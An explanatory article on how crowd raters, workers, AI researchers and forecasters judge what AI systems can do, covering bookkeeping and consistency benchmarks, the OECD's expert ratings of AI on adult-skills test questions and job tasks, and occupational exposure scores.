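# How crowds, workers, AI researchers and superforecasters judge what AI systems can already do

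## What it means to say that an AI system can do a task

Judgements of AI capability are people's estimates of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do, now or in the near future. Economists use them to work out which jobs AI may change, AI companies use them to decide when a system needs stricter safeguards, and governments use them when making policy. The estimates come from a range of people, from paid participants in online surveys to the researchers who build the systems. Later tests often show how accurate an estimate was, but only if the original question was definite enough to have an answer.

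The question "Can AI do a small firm's bookkeeping?" is too loose to test, but Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) came close to testing it in *APEX-Accounting*. Their employers, the AI evaluation company Mercor and the finance software company Ramp, had 42 accounting experts build ten invented companies, each with month-end ledgers, bank statements and invoices. The experts wrote 160 tasks typical of closing a month's books, such as reconciling two accounts or posting a supplier's bill, and a checklist of about 14 yes-or-no criteria for each task. Nine AI models attempted every task eight times. Another model marked the answers, and its verdicts matched the experts' majority verdict on 97% of the criteria in a trial sample.

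Whether an AI system can do a task depends partly on the model. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B met 24.4%. Newer models have since scored higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 71.5%, though on a revised set of 100 tasks, so the comparison with July is only approximate.

The computation budget matters almost as much. When Benchek and colleagues allowed $1 of computation per task, Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria, and at $50 it met 55.2%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which costs far less to run, met 47.2% at $1 and gained less than five percentage points at $50. Which model does the bookkeeping better therefore depends on how much the firm will spend.

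Once every model had a full set of tools, additional tooling made little difference for most of them. All nine could read files, edit spreadsheets, run code and operate accounting software. Without a way to open the firm's files, a model could not have started. The researchers then changed the harness, the program that passes instructions and tool results to the model, to one that also lets a model hand parts of the job to helper copies. xAI's Grok 4.5 gained 7.5 points, but the change for the seven other models that ran under both harnesses was too small to distinguish from chance.

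The number of tries and the standard of success affected the result most. Claude Fable 5 met more than half of the criteria but got a whole task right on a single try only 9.5% of the time. It produced at least one fully correct answer in eight tries on 20.1% of tasks, and eight correct answers out of eight on 1.9%. One success in eight helps a firm only if somebody can tell which of the eight sets of books is correct. Partial credit can also mislead. In a task about costs that a law firm had advanced to its clients, Muse Spark 1.1 met 11 of 24 criteria and caught a $2,950 labelling mistake, but it missed that $23,500 of fees were in the wrong account. The experts had built the task around that second error.

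A business may care more about what an AI system's wrong answers cost than about its share of correct ones. Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, planted errors in the accounts of 30 invented Brazilian companies and charged each AI auditor the expected legal cost of every error it missed, plus 250 reais for every false alarm. If the tax authority audited 5% of companies, Google's Gemini Hydrogen cost about 5,100 reais more per audit than a simple rule-checking program. If it audited 40%, Gemini Hydrogen cost about 3,300 reais less, though that second difference could be due to chance. They call these results exploratory because the AI systems could open a file that described the types of planted error. Even so, the example shows how the tax authority's audit rate can change the verdict on an AI system whose answers stay the same.

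None of this settles the original question. Leading models scored high on the larger pool of 599, so Benchek and colleagues kept only the companies with the hardest tasks. Their percentages therefore probably understate what AI can do with routine books. They also left out tax work, foreign currencies and every task in which the right move was to ask for missing information, which a small firm's bookkeeper often has to do.

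### Capability and a single performance

Capability is what a named AI system can do under stated conditions, such as its tools, its budget, the number of tries and the standard of success. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) give a fuller list in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*: a claim should identify the exact version of the system, any later training it received, its settings, how it was accessed (through an app or a programming interface), and who or what judged the answers and by which measure. They distinguish capability from impact, which is the effect a system has once people use it in real settings.

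A performance is what a system did on one occasion. AI models generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, a 2026 paper on diagnosing model weaknesses, therefore defines capability as a stable pattern over many similar test items. A single failure may come from random variation, an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answer. Failures are especially weak evidence that a system *cannot* do something. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report* that inability is hard to prove because results depend heavily on the examples and wording used.

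*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, measures the difference between answering a question correctly once and doing so reliably. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, in which the wording or the picture changes slightly but the reasoning stays the same. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then asked how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 19%.

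Some of that drop is arithmetic. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The leading models do better than that because they fail the same few questions repeatedly and get the rest right nearly every time.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong, so the test samples the weak spots of AI and is a poor guide to its error rate on everyday requests. The human comparison is incomplete. People working alone without tools got 91% of the original questions right, which is below the leading models' single-try score. But nobody asked them to answer sixteen times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%, which measures consistency.

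### Why AI ability looks uneven

People judge one another's abilities by inference. They assume that someone who can prove a theorem can also count the mugs on a table, and they are usually right. The same inference fails often enough for AI systems that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy described their intelligence as "jagged" in 2024.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 categories of question, on a scale where +1 means the same order of difficulty and −1 the exact reverse. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, both of which people found easy. The human and model figures come from overlapping but different sets of questions, all written to make models fail, so the order of the categories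 is more informative than the size of the gaps between them. Questions that all four human testers solved were also no easier for the models than questions that one tester missed, a result that matters more directly to anyone trying to guess what AI can do.

Models also perform unevenly on questions that look alike. In one family of four versions of a question about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version produced 78 wrong answers, while the other three together produced 11. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic analysis from January 2026, describes this pattern as pockets of competence and holes of error. A system that is very good on average can still be hard to use if its user cannot tell where it will make errors.

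There are several explanations for why AI abilities are uneven, and they may all be partly right. The most familiar is training data. Bengio and colleagues report a study in which AI models from 2025 or earlier correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but 12% of those about Ethiopia, a gap consistent with the scarcity of Ethiopian material in their training data. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) offers a mathematical theory in which training can make only a limited amount of adjustment, so improving one ability leaves less for others unless they share some structure. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network trained on a small artificial task learned a known intermediate step unevenly, which explained part of its later failures. Whether the same thing happens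 in large commercial models is still an open question.

More computation can correct some of a model's failures. When Kelly and colleagues let Gemini 4 Carbon reason at length before answering, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about pictures. Someone who had seen the model only on its low reasoning setting would have thought it weak at both.

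*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that people badly misjudge how AI's abilities will carry over from one task to another because they assume it has faculties it lacks. One of these is the ability to notice when work is going wrong and correct it, which lets people recover from mistakes even where a machine is better at each separate step. The argument is a persuasive warning to anyone judging AI, but showing how large the error is would require comparing people's judgements with test results.

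### Who judges, and what they judge

Researchers have put questions about AI ability to four main groups:

- **Crowd raters** have no special training in the task or in AI. Researchers usually recruit them online.
- **Domain workers** do the task for a living, as translators, programmers and laboratory biologists do.
- **AI researchers** build or study AI systems. They may know nothing about bookkeeping.
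- **Superforecasters** are generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions.

The groups overlap, since an AI researcher who is asked about programming is also a worker in that field. They also rarely answer the same question. A bookkeeper who says that AI is useless for reconciliations may be remembering a bad answer from last spring, while an AI researcher who disagrees may be thinking of a test score. Four kinds of judgement need to be kept separate because each has to be checked against a different measurement.

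| Judgement | Bookkeeping example | What can serve as the truth | What that measurement leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a task description | Could AI reconcile these two accounts? | The system's result on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule | Parts of the job that the test omits, such as chasing a missing receipt |
| Grading an output | Is this finished reconciliation correct? | Blind grading by experts who do not know whether a person or an AI produced it | How the work came about, and faults that show up only later |
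| Estimating one's own gain | How many hours did AI save me this month? | A randomised trial, in which chance decides who, or which task, gets AI | Other users, newer systems and, usually, the gain of any one person |
| Forecasting a score | What will the best model score next June? | The score on the agreed date | Whether a higher score means more useful work |

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has relied on AI researchers to rate AI's ability on test questions and job tasks from descriptions of them. Benchmarks are a natural but imperfect check on these ratings, because models may have seen the test questions during training, in which case their scores partly reflect memory. Mercor has extended several public benchmarks with newly written tasks, and most of the scores it lists are lower on the extended versions. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores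 87.5% on the original MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images and text, and 60.0% on the extension. Memory may not fully explain the differences, since the new tasks may also be harder or easier than the old ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist academic knowledge, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 44.9% to 70.7% on the extension.

Blind grading removes prejudice for or against AI, but graders can still honestly disagree. When three accountants marked the same answers for Benchek and colleagues, they were unanimous on 89% of the criteria, which were narrow statements of fact. Experts have more room to disagree about the overall quality of a report.

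Randomised trials of AI assistance come closest to measuring what an employer wants to know, and no benchmark can replace them. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that a model's accuracy when working alone does not reliably predict how well a person and the model do together. But trials are slow, and people have often moved on to a newer system by the time the results appear.

### How to measure the error in a judgement

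Suppose an AI system attempts five bookkeeping tasks and completes two of them. Before it starts, three people estimate how likely it is to complete each task. Ana says 80% for every task, and Ben says 40%. Chloe says 70% for each of the two tasks that the system later completes and 20% for each of the other three.

Signed error is the estimate minus the measured result, so it is positive when someone overrates the AI and negative when they underrate it. Ana expected an average success rate of 80% and the system achieved 40%, so her signed error is +40 percentage points. Ben and Chloe each expected 40% on average, so their signed errors are zero. Averaging signed errors can hide mistakes, because errors of +40 and −40 average to zero.

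Calibration is how closely a judge's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated judge gives 40% to a hundred events, about forty happen. Ben's forecasts fit that pattern exactly and Ana's were far too high. Chloe's look too cautious, because everything she put at 70% happened and nothing she put at 20% did, but with only five tasks that could be luck.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell one case from another. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* forecasts:

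Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Ben's forecasts were off by 0.6 on each of the two completed tasks and by 0.4 on each of the three failures, so his score is (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16) / 5 = 0.24.

| | Average forecast | Signed error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | +40 points | 0.40 |
| Ben | 40% | 0 | 0.24 |
| Chloe | 40% | 0 | 0.06 |

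Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, so Ana did worse than that and Ben barely did better. Ben knew how often the system would succeed overall, but not on which tasks. A firm deciding which tasks to hand over to the system would learn much more from Chloe.

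## AI researchers rating test questions and job tasks from their descriptions

Chloe's bookkeeping forecasts were useful because they separated the tasks the system could do from the ones it could not. Since 2016, the OECD has asked AI researchers to make the same kind of judgement about individual test questions and job tasks. It began with the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), a survey of how well people aged 16 to 65 read and handle numbers in everyday life. About 250,000 adults in 39 countries and economies took part between 2011 and 2018, so the OECD could compare ratings of AI with human results.

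In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether AI could solve each test question. By majority, they judged that AI could solve 55% of the literacy questions, according to the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021*. The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 with 11 raters, six of whom had taken part in 2016.

### How ratings became a verdict

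The 2021 raters worked in fields such as language processing, commonsense reasoning and computer vision. According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, they had two weeks to go through 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions online. The OECD had no reason to expect that anyone had built a system for this test, so it asked them to rate hypothetical systems that a research team could build by adapting current techniques with up to one year and USD 1 million. They had to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

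For each question, a rater chose a percentage in steps of 25, from 0% for a firm No through 50% for "Maybe" to 100% for a firm Yes, or answered "Don't know". These percentages mix the system's ability with the rater's confidence. One rater might choose 75% because they feel sure the system would answer correctly on three tries out of four, and another because they think it would succeed every time but are not certain. Such a rating is also hard to check for calibration, because it is unclear what should happen three times out of four.

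The OECD then turned the ratings into votes. It counted 0% and 25% as No and 75% and 100% as Yes, and left out the other answers. AI got credit for a question if more than half of the votes were Yes, and its estimated score was the share of questions it got credit for.

To test how firm these verdicts were, the OECD also applied a two-thirds majority and gave less weight to less certain votes, counting a 75% rating as three quarters of a Yes. Suppose eight raters give a definite answer, and six choose 75% while two choose 0%. In a plain count, six of the eight vote Yes, which is more than two-thirds. With the lower weight, Yes gets 4.5 votes out of eight, or 56%, which is less than two-thirds.

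| Rule | Literacy questions with a verdict (of 57) | Numeracy questions with a verdict (of 56) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 54 | 53 |
| Two-thirds majority | 48 | 18 |
| Two-thirds majority, less weight for unsure votes | 30 | 3 |

In the OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy*, a simple majority of raters judged that AI could answer all of the easiest literacy questions, 93% of those at the second of four difficulty levels and about 70% at the two hardest levels. The average adult gets 90% of the easiest questions right and 20% of the hardest. Individual raters' averages ranged from 46% for the most pessimistic to 100% for the most optimistic. One in five answers was "Maybe" or "Don't know".

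A stricter voting rule can raise the estimate of what AI can do. On the hardest literacy questions, AI's estimated score rose from 70% under the simple majority to 86% under the two-thirds majority. The stricter rule removed the questions that divided the raters, leaving seven of the ten that had a verdict under the simple majority, and the raters happened to rate AI higher on those seven.

The raters disagreed so much about numeracy that their combined verdict meant little. By simple majority, they judged that AI could answer 66% of the questions. But five raters gave it averages between 0% and 20%, and four gave it averages between 80% and 100%. These counts include four specialists who joined in 2022. The OECD could have averaged the ratings, as it did in 2016, but neither method works well when raters split evenly between Yes and No. The average of 50% makes AI look middling even if no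 rater believes it is, and the majority verdict depends on a single vote.

The raters also credited AI with fewer of the easiest numeracy questions (67%) than of those one level up (75%), a pattern not found in human results. Many numeracy questions use pictures, and one asks how many bottles are in a package. In 2016, AI got its lowest rating on that question because the packaging hides parts of the bottles. A machine can count easily but may fail to recognise what it should count, as with the coffee mugs in *Humanity's First Exam*.

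The OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* used these ratings to estimate how many workers AI might affect. About 59% of workers read every day at work and read no better than the level the raters thought AI had reached. For numeracy, the equivalent share is 27% if AI matches adults at the second proficiency level and 44% if it matches those at the third. The ratings put AI at the second level on some questions and at the third on others.

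### Why the raters disagreed

Raters disagreed mainly because some imagined more general systems than others did, and those who imagined narrow systems gave higher ratings. Although the OECD had asked for one system per subject, some raters treated each question, or each group of similar questions, as a separate problem and considered whether a team could train a system for it. Others pictured a system that could handle any question of the same kind, including ones not on the test.

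One literacy question shows two bar charts that rank ten countries and asks which two countries have values within a certain range. Nearly all the researchers agreed that charts were difficult for AI. The optimists argued that a team with enough similar charts could train a system to answer the question within the year. The pessimists replied that there was no general system for questions that combine text, arithmetic and images, and that building one would take breakthroughs that USD 1 million could not fund.

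The raters also differed over how much a system had to understand. Some thought it could answer certain literacy questions by finding the passage worded most like the question. Others accepted that this might work on a given question but thought a system would have to interpret meaning to handle the whole test and similar tests.

The two sides had given different answers because they had interpreted the question differently. In discussion, most of them agreed that existing techniques could solve most of the literacy questions one by one, given enough training examples, but that no system could yet handle the whole test as well as a highly skilled reader.

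The ratings of Vasile Rus, a language-processing researcher at the University of Memphis, show how large this effect could be. Rus took part in both rounds, and his average numeracy rating fell from 70% in 2016 to 2% in 2021. He explained that he had assumed a much more general system the second time.

Changes of this kind distorted the OECD's measure of progress. AI's estimated numeracy score fell by 14 percentage points between 2016 and 2021, which the OECD called implausible. The result also depended on whose ratings the OECD counted. At the third difficulty level, the estimate fell by 19 points for the full groups but rose from 54% to 93% for the six people who rated both times. In literacy, where the raters agreed more, the estimate rose from 55% to 80% for the full groups and from 48% to 85% for those six people.

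Discussion did not bring the ratings closer together. The OECD had based its procedure on the Delphi method, in which experts answer independently, see how the group answered and may then revise their answers. Ten days after the survey, the 11 raters discussed the results online for four hours, and each could see their own ratings next to the group average. They could then change their answers, but none did.

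The OECD therefore recruited four specialists in AI for mathematical reasoning, who rated the numeracy questions in September 2022. It gave them a fuller account of the skills the test measures, along with nine example questions, and asked them to describe a single system for the whole test before rating the questions. The specialists found the task clear, but their ratings still differed. One gave mostly low ratings, another mostly high ones, and two were in between.

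This time, the cause was the year that the instructions allowed for adapting AI systems to the test. Research on mathematical reasoning had sped up since the first survey, with new systems such as Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on quantitative problems. Three of the specialists thought AI was so close to passing the test that a year of engineering would be enough. The specialist who gave the lowest ratings judged the techniques available that month, but he also expected AI to pass within a year. When a technology changes within months, asking what it could do after a year of work is partly asking for a forecast. The OECD concluded that future instructions should allow less time.

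### Thirteen job tasks

In July 2022, the OECD asked 12 AI and robotics researchers to rate AI on 13 tasks from the practical and written exams that certify workers in Germany and the United States. The tasks came from six occupations, including dental assistance, nursing, metalwork and cosmetology. The researchers used the same scale as before and judged only whether AI could produce the required result, whatever method it used.

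The OECD's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* reports that 12 researchers' average confidence that AI could do a task ranged from 10% to 92%, depending on the task. Written questions for dental assistants, which mostly test knowledge, received high ratings, while tasks that required precise handwork received low ones. At least seven of the 12 researchers agreed on nine tasks, saying that AI could do four of them and could not do the other five.

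Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. In cosmetology, the researchers were on average 35% confident that a machine could give a manicure, which had a short description. Chemical waving, which involves winding hair onto rods and treating it with chemicals, had a much longer description, and their average confidence was 19%. A short description may make a task look simpler than it is by leaving out the steps where a machine would fail. One task was to build a three-dimensional computer model of an unspecified object, which could have been a cup or a car.

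The briefly described tasks may also have really been easier. A manicure probably requires less dexterity than chemical waving and carries less risk of injury. The OECD therefore drew no firm conclusion about bias. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to write a short and a long description of the same task and randomly assign each rater to one of them.

Even if length affects ratings, a longer description does not necessarily lead to a more accurate rating. The researchers pointed out that errors accumulate over successive steps. A machine that completes each of ten steps 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A rater who reads a list of steps may be reminded of this, but may also become too pessimistic, because a machine can sometimes reach the same result without following the human steps.

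Long descriptions had gaps too. The one for chemical waving did not mention hair type, which affects how long the product must stay on. Some of the researchers looked up cosmetic and engineering procedures online, and several admitted they knew too little about metalwork or cosmetology to compare the job with what robots can do. They suggested working with job analysts or people who know the occupation, though these people's ratings of job tasks have different weaknesses.

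The four robotics specialists were somewhat more confident than the other eight researchers, even about some of the physical tasks. With groups this small, the difference may just reflect who happened to take part. If it is real, it could be because the specialists know more about robots or because they are more optimistic about them, and the ratings alone cannot show which.

In September 2022, the OECD tried to reduce the guesswork by splitting nine of the tasks into underlying abilities, such as dexterity and language understanding. The researchers rated the level AI had reached in each ability and the level a human worker would need. Short videos of the work helped them picture it, but they found the abilities vaguely defined and the scale confusing, and many answered "Don't know" about AI's level. For some tasks, the results also contradicted those of the first survey. The OECD gave up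 on rating AI this way and looked for other uses for the tasks.

The ratings also went out of date quickly. In July, the researchers judged that writing concisely and in a suitable tone for the reader was a moderate challenge for AI. After ChatGPT came out in November, they told the OECD in later meetings that it had closed some of the gaps they had identified.

### What language models later scored

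The OECD also tested language models itself, using questions from a different survey, the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. It tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, released in November 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. The reading scores below come from the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* and the mathematics scores from its *Putting AI to the test* (2023).

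| | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' verdict on AI, PIAAC | 80% | 66% |
| Average adult, PIAAC | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5, PISA | 73% | 35% |
| GPT-4, PISA | 85% | 40% |
| Average student, PISA | lower than both models | 51% |

The first 11 researchers were told to allow a year for adaptation, and GPT-3.5 appeared about a year after they completed their survey. The two tests are not interchangeable, since they have different questions and people of different ages take them. If they were, the signed error of the raters' verdict would be +7 percentage points in reading and +31 in mathematics.

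Comparing AI with the people who took each test avoids part of this problem. In reading, the raters expected AI to do better than the average adult, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did better than the average student. In mathematics, the raters put AI nine points above the average adult, but GPT-3.5 scored 16 points below the average student and GPT-4 11 points below. The error was larger in mathematics, where the raters had also disagreed more. The average majority behind a verdict was 62% in numeracy, compared with 78% in literacy.

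This evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the raters overestimated AI's numeracy. The OECD tested general-purpose models, whereas the raters had allowed for a year of work on one particular test, which might have raised the mathematics scores considerably. For a general system, a score of 35% would be above all five pessimists' averages and far below those of the four optimists.

The researchers also made predictions for 2026. In the 2021 survey, more than half of those with a definite opinion on each literacy and numeracy question expected AI to be able to answer it by then. The four mathematics specialists also expected full success in numeracy. The resulting majority forecast of 100% may overstate the group's confidence, since a sizeable minority could have voted No on every question.

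Three researchers who predicted in 2016 what AI would be able to do by 2026 were more cautious. The OECD reports that, by majority, they expected AI to be able to answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. All three were among the most sceptical raters of AI's numeracy in 2016, so their forecast may not represent the whole group's views. In 2021, the OECD shortened the forecast period to five years, partly because researchers are used to planning three to five years ahead when they apply for grants.

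The later forecast now looks much closer to the truth. When it reasoned at length, Gemini 4 Carbon was almost always right on the mathematical and rule-following questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a forecast of 40% for hard numeracy questions looks far too low. Whether AI can answer *every* PIAAC question is less certain, because many use charts or pictures, and the same model was much less reliable on questions about pictures. Testing a current model on the PIAAC questions would show whether it can.

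### From ratings to capability indicators

In the foreword to *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023), the OECD announced that the project would combine expert judgement with direct tests of AI because experts had difficulty reaching consensus, especially on unfamiliar subjects. The project produced nine AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD published as a trial version in June 2025.

The indicators cover broad human abilities, such as language, problem solving, creativity and handling objects. Each indicator has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to full human equivalence. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales with the OECD, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. AI reaches a level only if it reliably shows the abilities described there. The rating applies to the best AI of any type, so no single system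 needs to reach all the levels shown.

Here, unlike in the PIAAC studies, experts decide what a benchmark score shows about a human ability and make their own estimates where no suitable test exists. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that researchers have tested language and vision for decades but have few formal tests of social interaction or creativity. The middle levels of a scale often have standard benchmarks, but experts estimated the upper levels even without solid measurements, so their judgement matters most where there is the least test data to correct it.

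The OECD placed AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Its *From PISA to AI* breaks some of these ratings down by type of system. It rates language models at level 3 in language but only level 1 in problem solving, because they made things up and failed when a problem changed slightly. It rates older systems that follow explicit logical rules at level 2 in problem solving.

The OECD published these ratings in June 2025 but had finalised them in November 2024, so they were already out of date. They left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such models could be expected to do better at problem solving, where language models had received the lowest rating. The ratings therefore probably understated what AI could do by June 2025.

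The OECD planned to update the ratings at the start of 2026 and to set up a panel of experts to answer questions about AI every month. The panel would focus on abilities that public benchmarks do not cover and could give early notice when researchers begin to make progress on them. Monthly surveys would also shorten the delay that made the earlier ratings become so outdated, though panel members could still disagree about what kind of system a question refers to.

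In mid-2026, the project page for the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* presented a new measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI, but no revised ratings. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) compares AI's level on the nine scales with the levels that each occupation requires. It finds that AI is closest to the requirements of administrative and routine information work, and furthest from those of jobs that involve complex decisions and responsibility for them. If the measure still relies on the November 2024 ratings, it leaves out all later progress, and AI may be closer to the requirements of some occupations than the measure indicates.

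## Workers, AI specialists and the hidden parts of a job

Tacit skill is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words. Written task descriptions tend to omit it, so anyone who judges AI from a description has to guess at it or overlook it. The OECD's description of chemical waving, for example, left out hair type. A hairdresser might leave it out too, because looking at the hair is so automatic.

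The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to find it. In 2014, the economist David Autor used this idea to explain which work computers had taken over. Conventional programs follow rules that somebody has written down, so computers took over calculation and record-keeping but not tasks whose rules nobody could spell out, such as cracking an egg or writing a persuasive paragraph. Autor called this obstacle Polanyi's paradox.

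A machine learning system trained on enough labelled photographs can learn to recognise faces even though no one has written down how to do it, and language models now write persuasive paragraphs. A skill that people find hard to describe is therefore not necessarily hard for AI. It is still hard to judge whether AI has such a skill, because people comparing AI with a worker may not know that the worker is using it.

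Outsiders may overrate AI because they do not see the hidden parts of a job. Someone who reads "reconcile two accounts" may picture matching two columns of numbers, while the bookkeeper is also remembering which customers pay two invoices at once. Insiders may have done this hidden work for so long that they forget how hard it is for beginners, and so overrate what beginners can achieve, with or without AI.

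Judgements about beginners matter because many questions about AI are about the people who use it. A government may want to know whether AI would let an untrained person do dangerous laboratory work. The answer depends on uplift, which is the difference between what people achieve with and without access to AI. To estimate uplift, a forecaster has to judge both the AI and how beginners would manage alone, and can get either wrong.

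### Exposure scores

Economists have had to deal with the hidden parts of many jobs at once when calculating exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Most scores rely on O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks 923 occupations into 18,796 task statements. Researchers have rarely been able to watch AI attempt those tasks, so they have asked people to judge what AI could do.

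In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers whether whole occupations could be automated. According to the review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), they also identified three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. All three involve a good deal of tacit skill. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock used crowdsourcing in 2018, and the review describes the people they consulted as workers in affected sectors.

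Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans had crowd raters link uses of AI to the human abilities that O*NET lists for each occupation, such as oral comprehension and inductive reasoning. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* warns that these raters' general perceptions may oversimplify what a job requires. For example, a rater could reasonably say that AI understands speech without knowing what a nurse needs to listen for.

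The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. Annotators who knew language models well rated tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-4 applied the same scoring guide. A task counted as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. By this measure, 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. The annotators estimated time savings in occupations that most of them had never worked in.

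Eloundou and colleagues warned that a list of tasks might leave out skills a competent worker tacitly needs, and that most of their analysis would fail if such lists misrepresent how people work. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Exposure Scores* that later policy studies often used the numbers without the warning. They also cite research showing that different exposure scores correlate only weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively.

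The scores depend heavily on the judge, even when the method stays the same. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin and colleagues gave three newer language models the Eloundou scoring guide and the same tasks, and the models agreed on as few as 57% of the ratings. The share of the average job's tasks that counted as exposed ranged from 14% to 51%, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. One model rated 3% of occupations as high risk, while another rated 51% as high risk.

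Lund and colleagues point out that the models' ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work, where tacit skill and personal relationships matter. The ratings differed less for purely physical or purely linguistic work. This fits the idea that the hidden parts of a job make it hard to rate. But the ratings may also have differed because they were based on different estimates of what AI can do, and without test results there is no way to tell which ratings were most accurate.

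Some newer scores are meant to rate tacit skill directly. Dominski and Lee's *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) has a separate category for tacit judgement, whose examples include a nurse who notices a patient's unspoken distress and a chef who adjusts a recipe to the quality of the ingredients. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) sorts tasks into three levels by how much tacit knowledge they need. It assigns the highest level to work that senior professionals do and the lowest to work that entry-level staff can do by following clear procedures.

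That scale partly measures seniority, but tacit knowledge need not depend on seniority. Polanyi used recognising a face as an example of tacit knowledge because everyone can do it without professional training. A separate category for tacit skill also doesn't solve the original problem, because the rater still has to find the skill in a written statement that may not mention it.

### What workers want and what AI researchers think is possible

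One way to learn about the hidden parts of a job is to ask the people who do it. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks between January and May 2025. They also asked 52 AI researchers and engineers to rate the same tasks. The resulting database, WORKBank, mainly compares what workers want with what the specialists think is possible, although it is often cited as a comparison of what the two groups believe about AI.

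Workers rated each task on two five-point scales. They rated how much they would want AI to do the task, supposing it could do so completely. A worker could answer "not at all" while being certain that AI would do the task perfectly. Workers also rated how much collaboration between them and the AI system would be needed to complete the task effectively, from none to essential.

Shao and colleagues treat the answers about collaboration as the level of human involvement workers want, although the question was about how much is needed. That wording makes the answers the closest thing in WORKBank to workers' judgements of what AI can do, but also makes them hard to interpret. A translator who answers "essential" may have seen AI make mistakes, or may enjoy translating.

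The AI specialists used the same scales to rate what existing systems could do. Shao and colleagues asked them because workers may know little about current AI. But the specialists mostly lacked experience of the jobs, and they had to judge tasks from short statements, such as one about analysing a borrower's finances to determine the risk of lending. At least two specialists rated each task, and they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.54 on whether AI could do the task and 0.51 on the human involvement it required, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

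On average, workers favoured automation for 46.1% of the tasks. Their desire for automation had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the specialists' ratings of AI's capability. People have no reason to want help only with tasks that AI does well, so the weak correlation does not show that either group was wrong about AI.

Workers and specialists chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of the tasks. Workers chose more involvement than the specialists thought necessary for 47.5%, and less for the remaining quarter. This is the pattern one would expect if workers know about difficult steps that the specialists cannot see.

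It could also have other causes. Workers were less keen to automate tasks that they enjoyed or that they feared losing their jobs over. In spoken answers about how they imagined using AI, 28% voiced fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% mentioned a lack of trust in AI's accuracy or ability, 23% mentioned losing their jobs and 16% mentioned AI's lack of human qualities. Only about one worker in eight therefore raised the most common complaint, doubts about AI's ability.

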